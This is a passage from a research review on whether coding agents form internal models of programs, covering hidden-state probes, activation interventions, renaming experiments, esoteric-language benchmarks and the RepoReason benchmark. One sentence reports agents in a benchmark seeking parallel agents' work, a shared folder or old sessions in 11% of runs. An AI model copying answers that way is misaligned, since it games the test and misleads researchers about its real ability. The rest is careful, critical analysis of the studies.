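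With shuffled labels, every probe fell to about 0.50. Scores for full correctness were lowest at the first layer and highest in the middle of the network. Probes trained on one benchmark also worked on the other without retraining. When transferred this way, Qwen's probes for full correctness scored 0.77 and 0.78, and Laguna's scored 0.65 and 0.67. The probes therefore detect a real and reasonably general signal, but what it represents is still an open question.

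The well-formedness probes may be detecting something superficial. At the first layer, a hidden state contains little more than the identity of the current token, yet Laguna's well-formedness probe on SWE-bench Pro already scored 0.76 there, close to its best of 0.78. SWE-bench Pro includes several programming languages, so the probe may have detected which language the code was in, which would help it predict well-formedness if some languages fail to compile more often than others. Consistent with this, the well-formedness probes dropped to near chance when Silva and colleagues applied them to the other benchmark.

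The score for full correctness rises a good deal after the first layer, but a probe could score well just by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. Every task starts with a program that fails the benchmark's tests, so the label is always "incorrect" until the agent makes its first edit. Suppose half of the recorded moments come before the first edit, and half of the later ones belong to correct programs. Two thirds of the "incorrect" moments then come before any edit, and a probe that detects only whether an edit has happened ranks all of those below the "correct" ones. It ties on the remaining third. Its AUC is 2/3 + 1/6, or about 0.83, even though it doesn't detect whether the edited code is correct.

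Those proportions are invented, so the matching number is a coincidence, but the example shows how high a score this cue could give. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in written reasoning, where success depended partly on how far along the chain a hidden state came from. Its control shuffles labels only among hidden states from the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for another, a gap that position alone can't explain. Silva and colleagues report no such control for coding agents.

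Another possible source is the text in the agent's context. If the agent has just run the tests and the output shows that they passed, the hidden state will probably reflect this. Registering that result takes no understanding of the program. A classifier given only the recent text would show how much the hidden states add, but the paper doesn't include this comparison either.

Even with better controls, this evidence would still be limited, because all four properties are yes-or-no facts about whether a program parses or compiles and how it does in tests, not about how its parts fit together. In the order-import program, a patch to `quantity.py` and a patch to `validate` both pass the visible test, so a probe for passing that test should give the same result for both. It would not show whether the agent had worked out that partner orders also go through `validate`.

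### Predicting edits the agent has not made

Silva and colleagues also claim that agents represent programs they haven't written yet. They trained separate probes to predict from the current hidden state whether the program would have a given property k steps later, for values of k up to 50. For Laguna, the AUC for full correctness fell from about 0.77 at k = 0 to about 0.55 at k = 25 on SWE-bench Verified, and from about 0.82 to about 0.65 on SWE-bench Pro. It then levelled off, and at k = 50 was still about 0.52 and 0.60 respectively. They call the distance over which prediction works the "latent programming horizon" and put it at roughly 25 steps.

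However, a step often leaves the program unchanged. The median trajectory has 52 steps and two edits, and 38% of trajectories have at most one edit. Suppose an agent edits `quantity.py` at step 20 and spends the next 30 steps reading files and running tests. The program is the same at step 47 as at step 22, so a probe that reads the current label at step 22 also predicts the label 25 steps ahead without any foresight.

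Jin and Rinard compared their probes on grid programs with a rule that predicts that the current state will continue. One command ahead, the rule scored 83.9 and the best probe scored 79.2. Two commands ahead, the probe scored 77.3 and the rule scored 75.6. In those programs, three of the five commands can change the facts that the probes predict. Labels in a coding agent's run change less often, so the same rule should be harder to beat there, but Silva and colleagues don't report its score. They also don't score their probes separately on cases in which the label changes between the present step and the predicted one.

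Task difficulty is another possible explanation, since an agent is more likely to end up with a correct program on an easy task, and signs of difficulty are available from the start. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that a probe could predict whether a model's code would be correct from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The result held after a control for prompt length. The model hadn't written any code yet, so the probe can't have detected a representation of finished code. It may have detected how hard the problem was for that model, or possibly some early plan.

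Splitting the data by task doesn't rule out this explanation. It stops a probe from memorising which tasks are easy, but a general sign of ease can carry over to new tasks, and even to another benchmark. Silva and colleagues also repeated the analysis with k no greater than 15, because the main version left out runs shorter than 50 steps. The pattern held, so the missing short runs don't explain it, but this check doesn't test whether unchanged labels or task difficulty do.

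The shape of the curve fits these two explanations quite well. A present label becomes less useful as more edits intervene, which would produce the steep fall, while a task's difficulty stays the same however far ahead the probe predicts, which would produce the plateau. Real anticipation of edits could also contribute, and the existing data could help show how much. Each task has up to ten runs, so researchers could compare runs of the same task at the same step, before the first edit, and check whether the probe gives higher scores to the runs that later succeed. If it does, task difficulty couldn't explain the difference.

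### Good predictions without the underlying structure

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, raise a broader doubt about whether accurate prediction shows that a network has learned a model of the world. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation the predictions account for) above 0.9999. The planets moved according to Newton's laws, so the network might have learned something equivalent to those laws.

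To find out, Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, although a network that already represented masses and distances should have learned this task easily. When they searched for the formula that best described the predictions, they got a different and physically meaningless one for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when it used predictions based on the true masses and distances.

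Vafa and colleagues' general method is the inductive bias probe. Unlike a linear probe, it retrains a network on many small, artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the underlying state, such as the position on an Othello board. If the network organises its inputs by that state, it should treat two move sequences that lead to the same board alike and usually distinguish sequences that lead to different boards. The probe scores both tendencies, with 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative.

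On Othello, an ordinary language-model network that had learned to play legal moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, while the same network without that training scored 0.71. The trained network did worse than the untrained one at distinguishing different boards, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. Further tests suggested why. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to draw the board, the networks often drew it wrongly, but the board they drew had the same legal moves as the real one. In the researchers' words, the networks recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move.

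Training on moves still gave the Othello network information that helped with a new question about the board. After that training, it learned to judge which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% without the training, even though it didn't consistently organise its inputs by board position. A coding agent could similarly represent enough of the order-import program to make the upload test pass without representing the route that partner orders take.

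Most of this evidence comes from networks trained on a single kind of data. Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of planets in five solar systems, with ten force values for each, and asked them to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. But the test was small, the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, and all three models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current coding agents.

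### Information a model uses

Information in a model's hidden states is decodable if a probe can recover it, but the model uses that information only if changing it would change the model's behaviour. Silva and colleagues claim only that the information is decodable, writing that "decodability is not causality". To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene on it, as Li and colleagues did when they altered the Othello board.

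Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, made similar interventions in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they averaged the effects of small changes over a thousand prompts. This gave them a direction in the hidden states that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They could then read which words were active at a given moment and swap one for another.

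Gurnee and colleagues asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model's activations represented the word "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this representation with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word also took effect at an earlier layer than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model was reasoning from "spider" to "8".

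They used the same method to find that a model planned ahead when completing a rhyming couplet. The model had "fight" active before it reached the end of the line, and wrote "coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light" in its activations, it wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it. This is causal evidence of planning, but over a few words rather than 25 steps of editing.

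Other experiments in the paper show that a fact can be readable from a model's activations even when a particular action doesn't depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. "Spanish" was readable in both cases, but only the answer about authors depended on it. The model must have used some other representation of the language to continue the text.

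A reading method can also miss information that the model is using. When a model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, but no character count appeared among the active words until the researchers asked for it. For a coding agent, then, neither a successful readout nor a failed one is enough to establish what guides the edit.

Gurnee and colleagues report a case in which concepts related to a bug became active while Sonnet 4.5 read some code, but they only observed this activity and did not intervene on it. Another finding is more directly relevant to agents: suppressing the active words hurt a model's performance on mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately. They infer that writing the steps down reduces the need to hold them internally. Coding agents write a good deal as they work, so part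 of any task model may be in the trajectory, and a probe of a single hidden state would then give an incomplete view.

Causal experiments on agents are at an early stage. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful explanations of models' internal mechanisms come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues that is a step towards agents. When they added the difference between two tools' typical activations to a model's hidden state, the model usually chose the other tool and adjusted its request to fit it. However, the model was making a single choice from a list of tools, not working through a long task.

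The closest experiments on coding agents use TACT, a method that adjusts hidden states during a run to curb overthinking and overacting. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) tested TACT and an adaptive version, which selects a different adjustment at each turn, on Qwen3.5-27B. The adaptive version improved results on SWE-bench Verified and the 89-task Terminal-Bench 2.0, so changing an agent's hidden states can change how well it does real programming work. But TACT alters general behavior, such as how readily the agent acts, so these results don't show whether the agent uses any particular fact about the program.

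A direct test would change one such fact. Researchers would look for the part of the hidden state that represents partner orders passing through `validate`, alter it to represent them bypassing it, and see whether the agent put its check somewhere else. However, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that different interventions can produce the same behaviour, so even a successful one may not recreate an activation that the model would use by itself.

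## How far agents depend on names, familiar code and other surface cues

Researchers can also test for a task model through the agent's behavior, by changing how a program looks but not its logic and checking whether the agent still performs as well.

### Changing the surface and keeping the logic

In the order-import program, someone could remove a cue by renaming `quantity.py` to `mod_c.py`. They could plant a false one by swapping the names `tidy` and `validate` everywhere, so that the function called `tidy` rejects bad orders. Or they could make the code unfamiliar by asking for the same program in a language that is rare in the model's training data.

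If the agent then does worse, it did not necessarily rely on the cue. Meaningless names make a program slower for anyone to read. Renaming can also make memorised facts useless, as in an experiment that renamed the whole of Pydantic, a Python library. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) therefore adds a stricter test by checking whether a model's answers move in the direction that a misleading name suggests. An agent that puts its check in the function now called `validate` was probably misled by the name, whereas one that puts it somewhere unrelated may just have been confused.

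A score that stays steady when names are changed is also ambiguous, because an agent can run the program to find out what it does, and then the names matter much less.

### Remembered repositories

Models are most familiar with code they saw in training, which for several models includes some of the repairs in SWE-bench Verified. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which advanced models named the file containing the bug with up to 76% accuracy without seeing how the repository was organised. This is a big advantage because more than 80% of the tasks need edits to only one file.

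A model can also get such a score by guessing. A problem report often mentions a function or feature, and a model that knows how Python projects are usually laid out can guess the file from that. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a test that better separates recall from guessing. Human experts split each problem report into pieces, from broad to specific, and show them to the model a few at a time. The model also gets the task's identifier, but no code, tests or repair. After each round, the experts check whether its answer contains details of the real task that have not yet appeared in the prompt. If it does, they can stop and ask for more concrete evidence of recall. A model is much less likely to guess several exact details of a particular repair than to guess a likely file name.

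Benchmark designers can also avoid famous projects. Cai, Lyu and colleagues based the questions in *SWE-QA-Pro* on little-known repositories, because models can answer questions about popular ones from memory.

### Hiding the cues in a repository

Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved, and no more than three in 88.0%. It may have needed so few files because it remembered the project or matched names, but a clear problem report and a small repair could also explain this.

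To find out how much the agents needed the direct route, they made three changes to each repository:

- They replaced direct imports with a chain of four intermediate files, so that an import line no longer showed where the code came from.
- They renamed the file that needed the repair and put a folder with its old name in its place, which passed requests on to the renamed file. Nearby they added fake files that closely resembled the real one but differed in details.
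- They moved constants out of the code into separate data files.

The programs behaved as before, and the agents had the same problem reports to resolve. Across eight models in the mini-swe-agent harness, the average share of tasks solved fell from 66.80% to 49.78%, while the number of files opened rose from 4.77 to 13.24. GPT-4.1's score fell by more than half, from 38.4% to 18.2%. The two models with the best original scores lost the least. MiniMax-M2.7 went from 78.2% to 65.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 75.2% to 63.2%. Each of the three changes hurt performance on its own.

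Agents clearly benefit from file names and direct imports. But the changes also make the work harder, because an agent now has to follow longer chains of imports and tell the real file from its copies, which would slow a human programmer too. The 17-point drop therefore combines the loss of cues, the loss of any advantage from remembering the project's layout, and the extra reasoning required, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The agents also kept about three quarters of their original score, which would be hard to explain if they worked mainly by matching file names.

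### Missing and misleading names

Other experiments change only the names inside the code. *When Names Disappear* (2025) replaces the names of variables and methods. A model could summarise what a Minesweeper game was for when it had the original names, but described the code line by line when they were replaced. This result is unsurprising, since names carry much of the information about a program's purpose, and a person might also struggle to recognise the game without them.

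In the same work, the models also got worse at predicting a program's output when the names were changed, both on code rich in meaningful names and on competition problems, where names matter less. This result is more telling than the first because a program's output doesn't depend on what its variables are called. A reader who simply followed the logic would do equally well, so the models must have been relying partly on the names.

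*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an experiment on an older family of code models in which shuffled or misleading names hurt performance more than random strings did. The paper itself tested Claude Opus 4.6 on turning deliberately obscured code back into readable code. When the obscured code contained wrong but plausible names, the model kept them in its reconstruction. It may still have understood what the functions did, since a programmer restoring old code may also keep a name they suspect is wrong because they have no better one. An error in the restored logic or in a later edit would be needed to show that the name misled the model.

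Predicting a program's output is also an odd test for a coding agent, which can just run the code. The relevant question is which difficulties remain when agents have tools.

### What tools make easy

Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, examined this with a benchmark called CABRA. They generated small programs rather than taking code from existing projects, so no model can have memorised them. In these programs, functions call one another and each performs a random calculation. They wrote five kinds of editing task, including deleting functions that never run and passing a new parameter down through a chain of calls. They made the tasks larger in four ways, with sizes from 5 to 200.

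| What grows | What the task demands | How agents handled it |
|---|---|---|
| Functions to edit | Carrying a change through the whole chain of calls | Wrote scripts that parse the code and move variables |
| Functions to leave alone | Finding the relevant code among distractions | Searched the text for names |
| Steps in a calculation that decides which branch runs | Working out which copy of the code to edit | Ran the calculation |
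| Extra instructions | Adding many specified comments, checks and variables | Made more edits, and most agents slipped at 200 instructions |

There were 6,840 tasks. A solution counted as correct only if every function gave the same results as in a reference program on 50 random inputs. Some tasks had further checks. Eight models, ranging from the freely available GPT-OSS 120B to GPT-5.5, attempted the tasks without tools, writing out the whole edited program in one answer. Six models worked as agents in GitHub Copilot's harness: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7.

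Without tools, every model got worse as the tasks grew. With tools, the agents mostly stayed near perfect, and their scores fell only on the tasks where the list of instructions grew. Opus 4.7 held up even on those. On the largest tasks of the other three kinds, GPT-5.4 Mini with tools did better than GPT-5.5 without them, so the tools made more difference than the choice of model.

These scores are weak evidence of whether an agent can keep track of a program of 200 functions. To pass a parameter down a chain of calls, the agent needs to understand the rule for the change well enough to write a script that edits the individual functions. It then has a model of the edit but only a limited model of the program, which is enough for many real tasks.

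Balepur and colleagues hypothesise that agents may still struggle with tasks that require a lot of understanding and few edits. They base this on the agents' tool calls, which a small language model sorted into reading, analysing, searching, editing, testing and other uses. The model's labels matched a human's 94% of the time. As the number of functions in a task grew, the agents used more text to read and analyse code, but not to edit it.

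They looked for the same pattern in published runs of six models on SWE-bench Verified, and the evidence there is weak. Success correlated at -0.200 with the number of reading and analysis calls and at -0.159 with the number of lines edited, so these account for about 4% and 2.5% of the variation in success, respectively. In a separate analysis that allowed for differences between the models, the total amount of text an agent produced predicted failure better than its reading and analysis calls did. The direction of cause is also unclear. Difficult code may lead to failure, but an agent that is stuck will probably keep reading, so failure may also lead to more reading.

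### Merging two classes

Balepur and colleagues tested their hypothesis more directly with a task that is hard to script. The agent receives two classes (bundles of code) that perform almost the same calculation. It has to move everything they share into a common parent class and leave only the real differences behind. Here is a small example of the same kind:

```python
class CalculateA(Calculate):
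    def compute(self, a, b):
        c = 3 * a + b
        d = c - 2 * b
        return d * a

class CalculateB(Calculate):
    def compute(self, x, y):
        p = x + x + x
        q = y + p
        r = q + 2 * y
        return x * r
```

No line is the same in both classes, so a tool that compares text will report that everything differs. In fact, both classes begin by computing three times the first input plus the second, and both end by multiplying by the first input. They differ only in the middle, where A subtracts twice the second input and B adds it. The best solution keeps one line in each class:

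```python
class Calculate:
    def compute(self, a, b):
        c = 3 * a + b
        d = self.custom_compute_1(c, b)
        return d * a

class CalculateA(Calculate):
    def custom_compute_1(self, c, b):
        return c - 2 * b

class CalculateB(Calculate):
    def custom_compute_1(self, c, b):
        return c + 2 * b
```

Running the code helps only partly. An agent could give both classes the same inputs and look for variables with equal values, which would show that `c` matches `q`. But the real difference between the classes also changes the later values, so the agent has to recognise that the last line performs the same operation in both even though the results differ.

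The generated classes had between 5 and 200 lines each, and accuracy fell as the classes got longer. At 50 lines, Opus 4.7 still solved nearly every task, while the other agents solved fewer. Most of the models without tools stayed below 50% accuracy at every length.

To see which disguises caused trouble, Balepur and colleagues switched them on and off in 50-line classes:

- **Renamed variables.** When both classes kept the same variable names, accuracy rose more than when any other disguise was removed. This was true of all six agents.
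- **Split and merged lines.** Spreading one calculation over several lines, or joining several into one, caused large drops for some agents, especially the Gemini models. So did writing `3 * a` as `a + a + a`.
- **More real differences.** Accuracy fell for every agent as the number of differing lines went from one to three to five.

Opus 4.7 did so well on 50 lines of code that the disguises had little visible effect, so the researchers tested it again on 200 lines. Like the other models, it had trouble with calculations spread over several lines, and unchanged names helped it most.

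Balepur and colleagues suggest that agents may rely on shallow naming to understand code. Their results fit this, but the agents may also be using names as any sensible programmer would. If both classes use the name `c` for the same quantity, the name is good evidence about which lines correspond. Renaming removes that evidence and leaves the agent more to work out.

Renaming can also mislead agents by giving unrelated variables the same name. In one sample pair from the paper, the variable `af` holds an early result in one class and a quite different, late result in the other. Part of the damage may therefore come from agents treating unrelated variables as if they were connected. Testing a version in which the two classes share no names would separate this effect from that of the extra work renaming creates.

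### Poor understanding or caution?

When agents failed at merging, the program still behaved as it had before in over 90% of cases. They usually failed because they left too many lines in the two separate classes, which means they had missed shared code or had decided not to merge it.

This might be a failure to see that two lines do the same thing, or it might be caution. An agent that isn't sure whether two lines are equivalent can leave both, and the program will still work. In most real projects that would be the better choice, because some repetition does less harm than a bug. The prompt did ask for as few lines as possible in the separate classes, so a cautious agent still failed to follow its instructions, but that is a different fault from misreading the code.

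When Balepur and colleagues repeated the test at different lengths and told the agents that the classes differed in exactly one line, accuracy was much higher. An agent with six unmerged lines in each class now had evidence that it hadn't finished, and in many cases it could evidently finish the job. So a good part of the original failure came from stopping too early rather than from being unable to tell whether lines were equivalent.

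However, an agent might have stopped because it wrongly believed that the remaining lines differed, not because it was cautious. The hint would have corrected that belief, so its effect is consistent with either explanation. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking the agent, before it edits, to mark each remaining pair of lines as equivalent, different or uncertain. Many wrong answers of "different" would suggest poor understanding, and many answers of "uncertain" would suggest caution.

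The scoring also exaggerates the effect of length, because a single shared line left unmerged fails the task. If an agent judged each line correctly 99.5% of the time, however long the program, and its errors were independent, it would get every line right in about 95% of 10-line programs, 78% of 50-line programs and 37% of 200-line programs. Counting the lines each agent left unmerged would show whether its judgement gets worse as programs get longer.

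The agents may also have copied from each other. Balepur and colleagues found that some had looked for the work of agents running in parallel, and that in 11% of runs, agents had used a shared folder or searched old sessions. When they repeated part of the experiment with four of the agents isolated from one another, they got similar results.

Despite these qualifications, the merging task is good evidence that agents depend partly on surface form. They found the same logic harder to handle when its names or layout changed, even with tools to analyse it. The task is weaker evidence that agents fail to understand code, because their edits nearly always preserved the code's behaviour.

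### Programming in an unfamiliar language

If agents rely on pattern matching, they should do badly where they have little familiar code to draw on. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states that language models' coding ability typically collapses in unfamiliar languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) seemed to confirm this with deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck has no variables or functions, only eight single-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid that the computer can move through in four directions. The problems were simple, such as sorting numbers or finding a greatest common divisor. Models solved all of them in Python, but the best result in any of the strange languages was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98.

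*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) gave the same problems to agents. Each agent worked through 80 problems per language in one session and could keep files from one problem to the next. It could run its programs without limit but had only three attempts at the hidden tests. The table shows how many problems each agent solved and its published score on SWE-bench Verified.

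| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning effort) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 76.8% |

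GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98 rose from 11.2% to 100% once it had a harness with tools, files and repeated attempts. Kimi K2.5, by contrast, solved almost nothing in three of the four languages even with tools, although it came within three points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Models with similar scores on familiar Python projects can evidently have very different abilities.

The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly, an approach Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. On one of the easy Brainfuck problems, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte program by hand, which failed the hidden tests. Opus then wrote a Python generator, which nobody had suggested, and its 24,500-byte output passed them all. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell, track its position and reuse the same routine in later problems.

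Sharma and colleagues then banned generators. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 solved 27 problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. The ban also removed the agents' command-line access, so some of the drop may come from losing other uses of scripts. The generator's language mattered less. Opus solved 63 problems with JavaScript generators and 55 with Rust generators, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79 respectively.

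The weaker agents had more trouble implementing the method than thinking of it. When Sharma and colleagues described it to them in words, Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 12 on Brainfuck and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8. When they also supplied working Python building blocks, but no solutions to any of the problems, Sonnet reached 64 and GPT-5.4 mini reached 53. Haiku 4.5 could hardly use the building blocks and only went from 4 to 7.

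It is unclear how unfamiliar these languages were to the models. Far less public code exists in them than in ordinary languages, but the languages are public, and nobody outside the companies knows what the training data contained. The prompt also included a reference card listing each language's main commands, useful patterns and common mistakes. The agents therefore had to apply the rules rather than discover them, in long programs where one misplaced symbol can ruin the result.

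The agents succeeded by turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, which fits a pattern-matching account. They seem to do this in ordinary languages too. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* reports that agents working in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml sidestep the languages they know less well by trying out their solutions in Python first. Familiar code clearly matters a great deal to them, but a Python program that generates correct Brainfuck must still respect how Brainfuck's cells, pointer and loops behave. The agent can write parts of such a generator from habit and repair others by trial and error, but routines that keep working for dozens of different problems amount to a usable model of the language, which the agent keeps in its files.

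## Whether agents can combine facts from many parts of a codebase

An agent that merges two classes can see both, but in most projects the facts that determine a change are spread over several files, and the agent has to combine them itself. It can fail because there is too much to read, it loses track of a long calculation, or it never draws the conclusion that the facts together support.

### Reading, simulating and joining

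Three questions about the order-import program show the difference. An agent has to read all six files to find out whether anything in the program alters a customer's name, but it only has to notice the right line, not calculate anything. It needs to read much less code to work out how many orders the program saves from a particular 200-row spreadsheet, but it has to take every row through both stages and keep count. It needs one fact each from `feed.py`, `runner.py` and `stages.json` to decide whether a new check in `validate` will stop a bad partner order. This last question takes little reading and almost no calculation, but the agent can't answer it from any single file.

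Only the last question mainly tests integration. Real tasks usually involve all three demands, which tend to grow together because a result that depends on many sources often takes more code and more steps to produce.

### A benchmark made from unit tests

In *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, Li, Su and Lyu (2026) tried to measure the three demands separately. Their benchmark, RepoReason, has 2,492 questions from seven Python projects, which range from a 1,200-line caching library to SymPy, a mathematics library with 776,000 lines. Each question shows the agent the code of a test but hides a value that the test expects. The agent explores the project and fills in the missing value. In one of the easier questions, a cache with room for two items receives two, and the agent has to say how many it now holds.

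The models had probably seen the original tests in training, so Li and colleagues built new ones in three steps:

1. GPT-5.2 rewrites the test. It renames variables and changes the inputs but keeps the calls to the project's functions, so the reasoning stays similar while the memorised answer becomes wrong. In one SymPy test, the equation 2 sin x = cos x became 3 sin x = 2 cos x.
2. The researchers run the rewritten test and record the value that the code produces. The correct answer therefore comes from the program and not from a model.
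3. They drop questions whose answers could vary between runs, questions with several right answers, and most of those that exercise very little code.

DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus answered 73.2% of the questions correctly in their original form and 61.0% after the rewriting, which suggests that memory had been helping it.

Li and colleagues measure the demands of a question by recording which lines run during the test. They then work backwards from the hidden value and keep only the lines that affected it, a technique called dynamic slicing. They calculate three numbers from this slice. The table includes their example from the library toolz, in which a function called `accumulate` turns the list 2, 1, 4, 3, 7 into the running totals 2, 3, 7, 10, 17.

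| Demand | Measure | What it counts | `accumulate` | Average question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Effective sliced volume (ESV) | Lines of code in every function that contributed to the value | 59 | 394 |
| Simulating | Mutation chain length (MCL) | How many times the relevant lines ran in total | 35 | 94 |
| Joining | Dependency fan-in (DFI) | Variables that the relevant lines read but never set | 3 | 8.3 |

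One weakness of DFI is that the names it counts, which come from outside the slice, need not be independent facts or come from different places. In the example, the DFI of 3 counts `add`, `initial` and `no_default`, but the last two appear together in the first line of the function, where one is the default value of the other.

Five models from 2025 answered the questions in the OpenHands harness, where they could read and search the project but not run code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 67.0% correct. Accuracy fell as each of the three measures rose. Li and colleagues report that it dropped sharply once the relevant functions exceeded 600 lines and declined again beyond 100 executed steps. When a value depended on more than 20 outside variables, every model except Claude fell below about 40%. Li and colleagues conclude that agents have an "aggregation deficit" and that combining facts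 is the main barrier.

### Is joining the main barrier?

The evidence for this conclusion is a set of correlations between each of the three measures and whether a model answered correctly. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, with accuracy falling as the measure rose. The last column of the table was calculated for this report from the published accuracy figures for each project. It shows the correlation between whether a question was about SymPy and whether the model answered it correctly.

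| Model | Correct | Reading | Simulating | Joining | SymPy question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0% | −0.161 | −0.122 | −0.225 | −0.276 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 61.0% | −0.152 | −0.122 | −0.157 | −0.264 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.9% | −0.188 | −0.158 | −0.234 | −0.345 |
| Kimi K2 | 54.7% | −0.130 | −0.117 | −0.195 | −0.249 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50.6% | −0.148 | −0.154 | −0.196 | −0.222 |

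Of the three measures, joining correlates most strongly with every model's results, but the correlation is weak. For GPT-5.2 it is −0.234, so DFI accounts for about 5% of the variation in its results. That share is small partly because single right-or-wrong answers are noisy, and the effect is still large enough to matter. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points for every 7.5 additional variables. But if joining were the main barrier, one would expect it to explain more of the variation.

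The three measures also overlap, so Li and colleagues calculated how strongly each one correlates with GPT-5.2's accuracy when the other two are held constant. The correlations for reading and simulating shrank almost to zero (−0.004 and −0.021), and the correlation for joining, which DFI measures, shrank to −0.127. This is their best evidence that DFI captures something the other measures miss, although with those held constant it accounts for only 1.6% of the variation.

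The comparison favours DFI in two ways. First, the measures for reading and simulating have very long tails, with standard deviations about twice their averages, while DFI is more evenly distributed. This kind of correlation assumes a linear relationship, so it can understate the effect of a measure that matters little up to some point and a lot beyond it, which is how Li and colleagues describe reading. Correlating ranks instead of raw values would be fairer. Second, Li and colleagues recorded function calls only to a depth of three. In samples of 100 questions per project, removing this limit multiplied the recorded calls by 12 in SymPy and by 48 in Jinja2, a library for filling in text templates. They argue that the extra calls are mostly low-level machinery. If some of them matter, however, the figures for reading and simulating are too low in these projects, and controlling for a badly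 measured quantity removes only part of its effect.

A more serious problem is that the questions differ in subject. GPT-5.2 answered 36% of the SymPy questions correctly and 71% of the others. Whether a question was about SymPy explains about 12% of the variation in GPT-5.2's results, more than twice as much as DFI does, and it explains more than DFI for all five models. SymPy questions often require algebra that an agent would normally do by running code. If they also have more outside variables than other questions, some of the difficulty attributed to joining facts comes from doing algebra without running the code. Calculating the correlations within each project would show whether this is the case, but Li and colleagues don't report DFI separately for each project.

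Accuracy also fell with general difficulty. GPT-5.2 first sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard, and later answered 76%, 54% and 31% of them correctly, respectively. The correlation between difficulty and accuracy is about −0.36, again stronger than DFI's. But the sorting instructions listed "multi-layer dependencies" as a sign of a hard question, so controlling for difficulty could also remove some of the real effect of having to combine facts.

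RepoReason therefore shows that five models from 2025 did worse on questions with more inputs, but it doesn't show that combining those inputs was their main problem. It is also an unusual test for a coding agent, which could run the code and print the value. In experiments by Balepur and colleagues, agents with tools did long calculations almost perfectly.

### Two answers that left out a fact

Li and colleagues describe two failures in detail. In the first, a Jinja2 template groups five people by city and uses San Francisco for anyone without one. The agent correctly placed Cora, who has no city, in San Francisco, but it gave her a second San Francisco group of her own. Jinja2 sorts the list before grouping it, so everyone from the same city should be together. The agent had read the documentation that describes this sorting and had handled the other parts of the problem correctly, so this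 is good evidence that it failed to combine the facts it had.

In the second failure, the agent had to list the routes between points in a network, using at most two links. It reconstructed the network correctly but included routes with three and four links. Li and colleagues interpret this too as a failure of integration, but the limit, `cutoff=2`, was in the test code that the agent received with the question, on the same line as the call it was analysing. Applying the limit didn't require combining facts from distant files, and the agent may simply have overlooked it. Li and colleagues call the pattern "partial integration followed by breakage", but two chosen examples can't establish how common it is.

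### Local and system-level repair

In *Breakpoint*, Hariharan, Girit and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar distinction in 930 repair tasks they generated from 30 Python projects. In some tasks, they deleted the body of a function and told the agent which function to rebuild. In others, a language model planted a subtle bug, and the agent saw only which tests failed.

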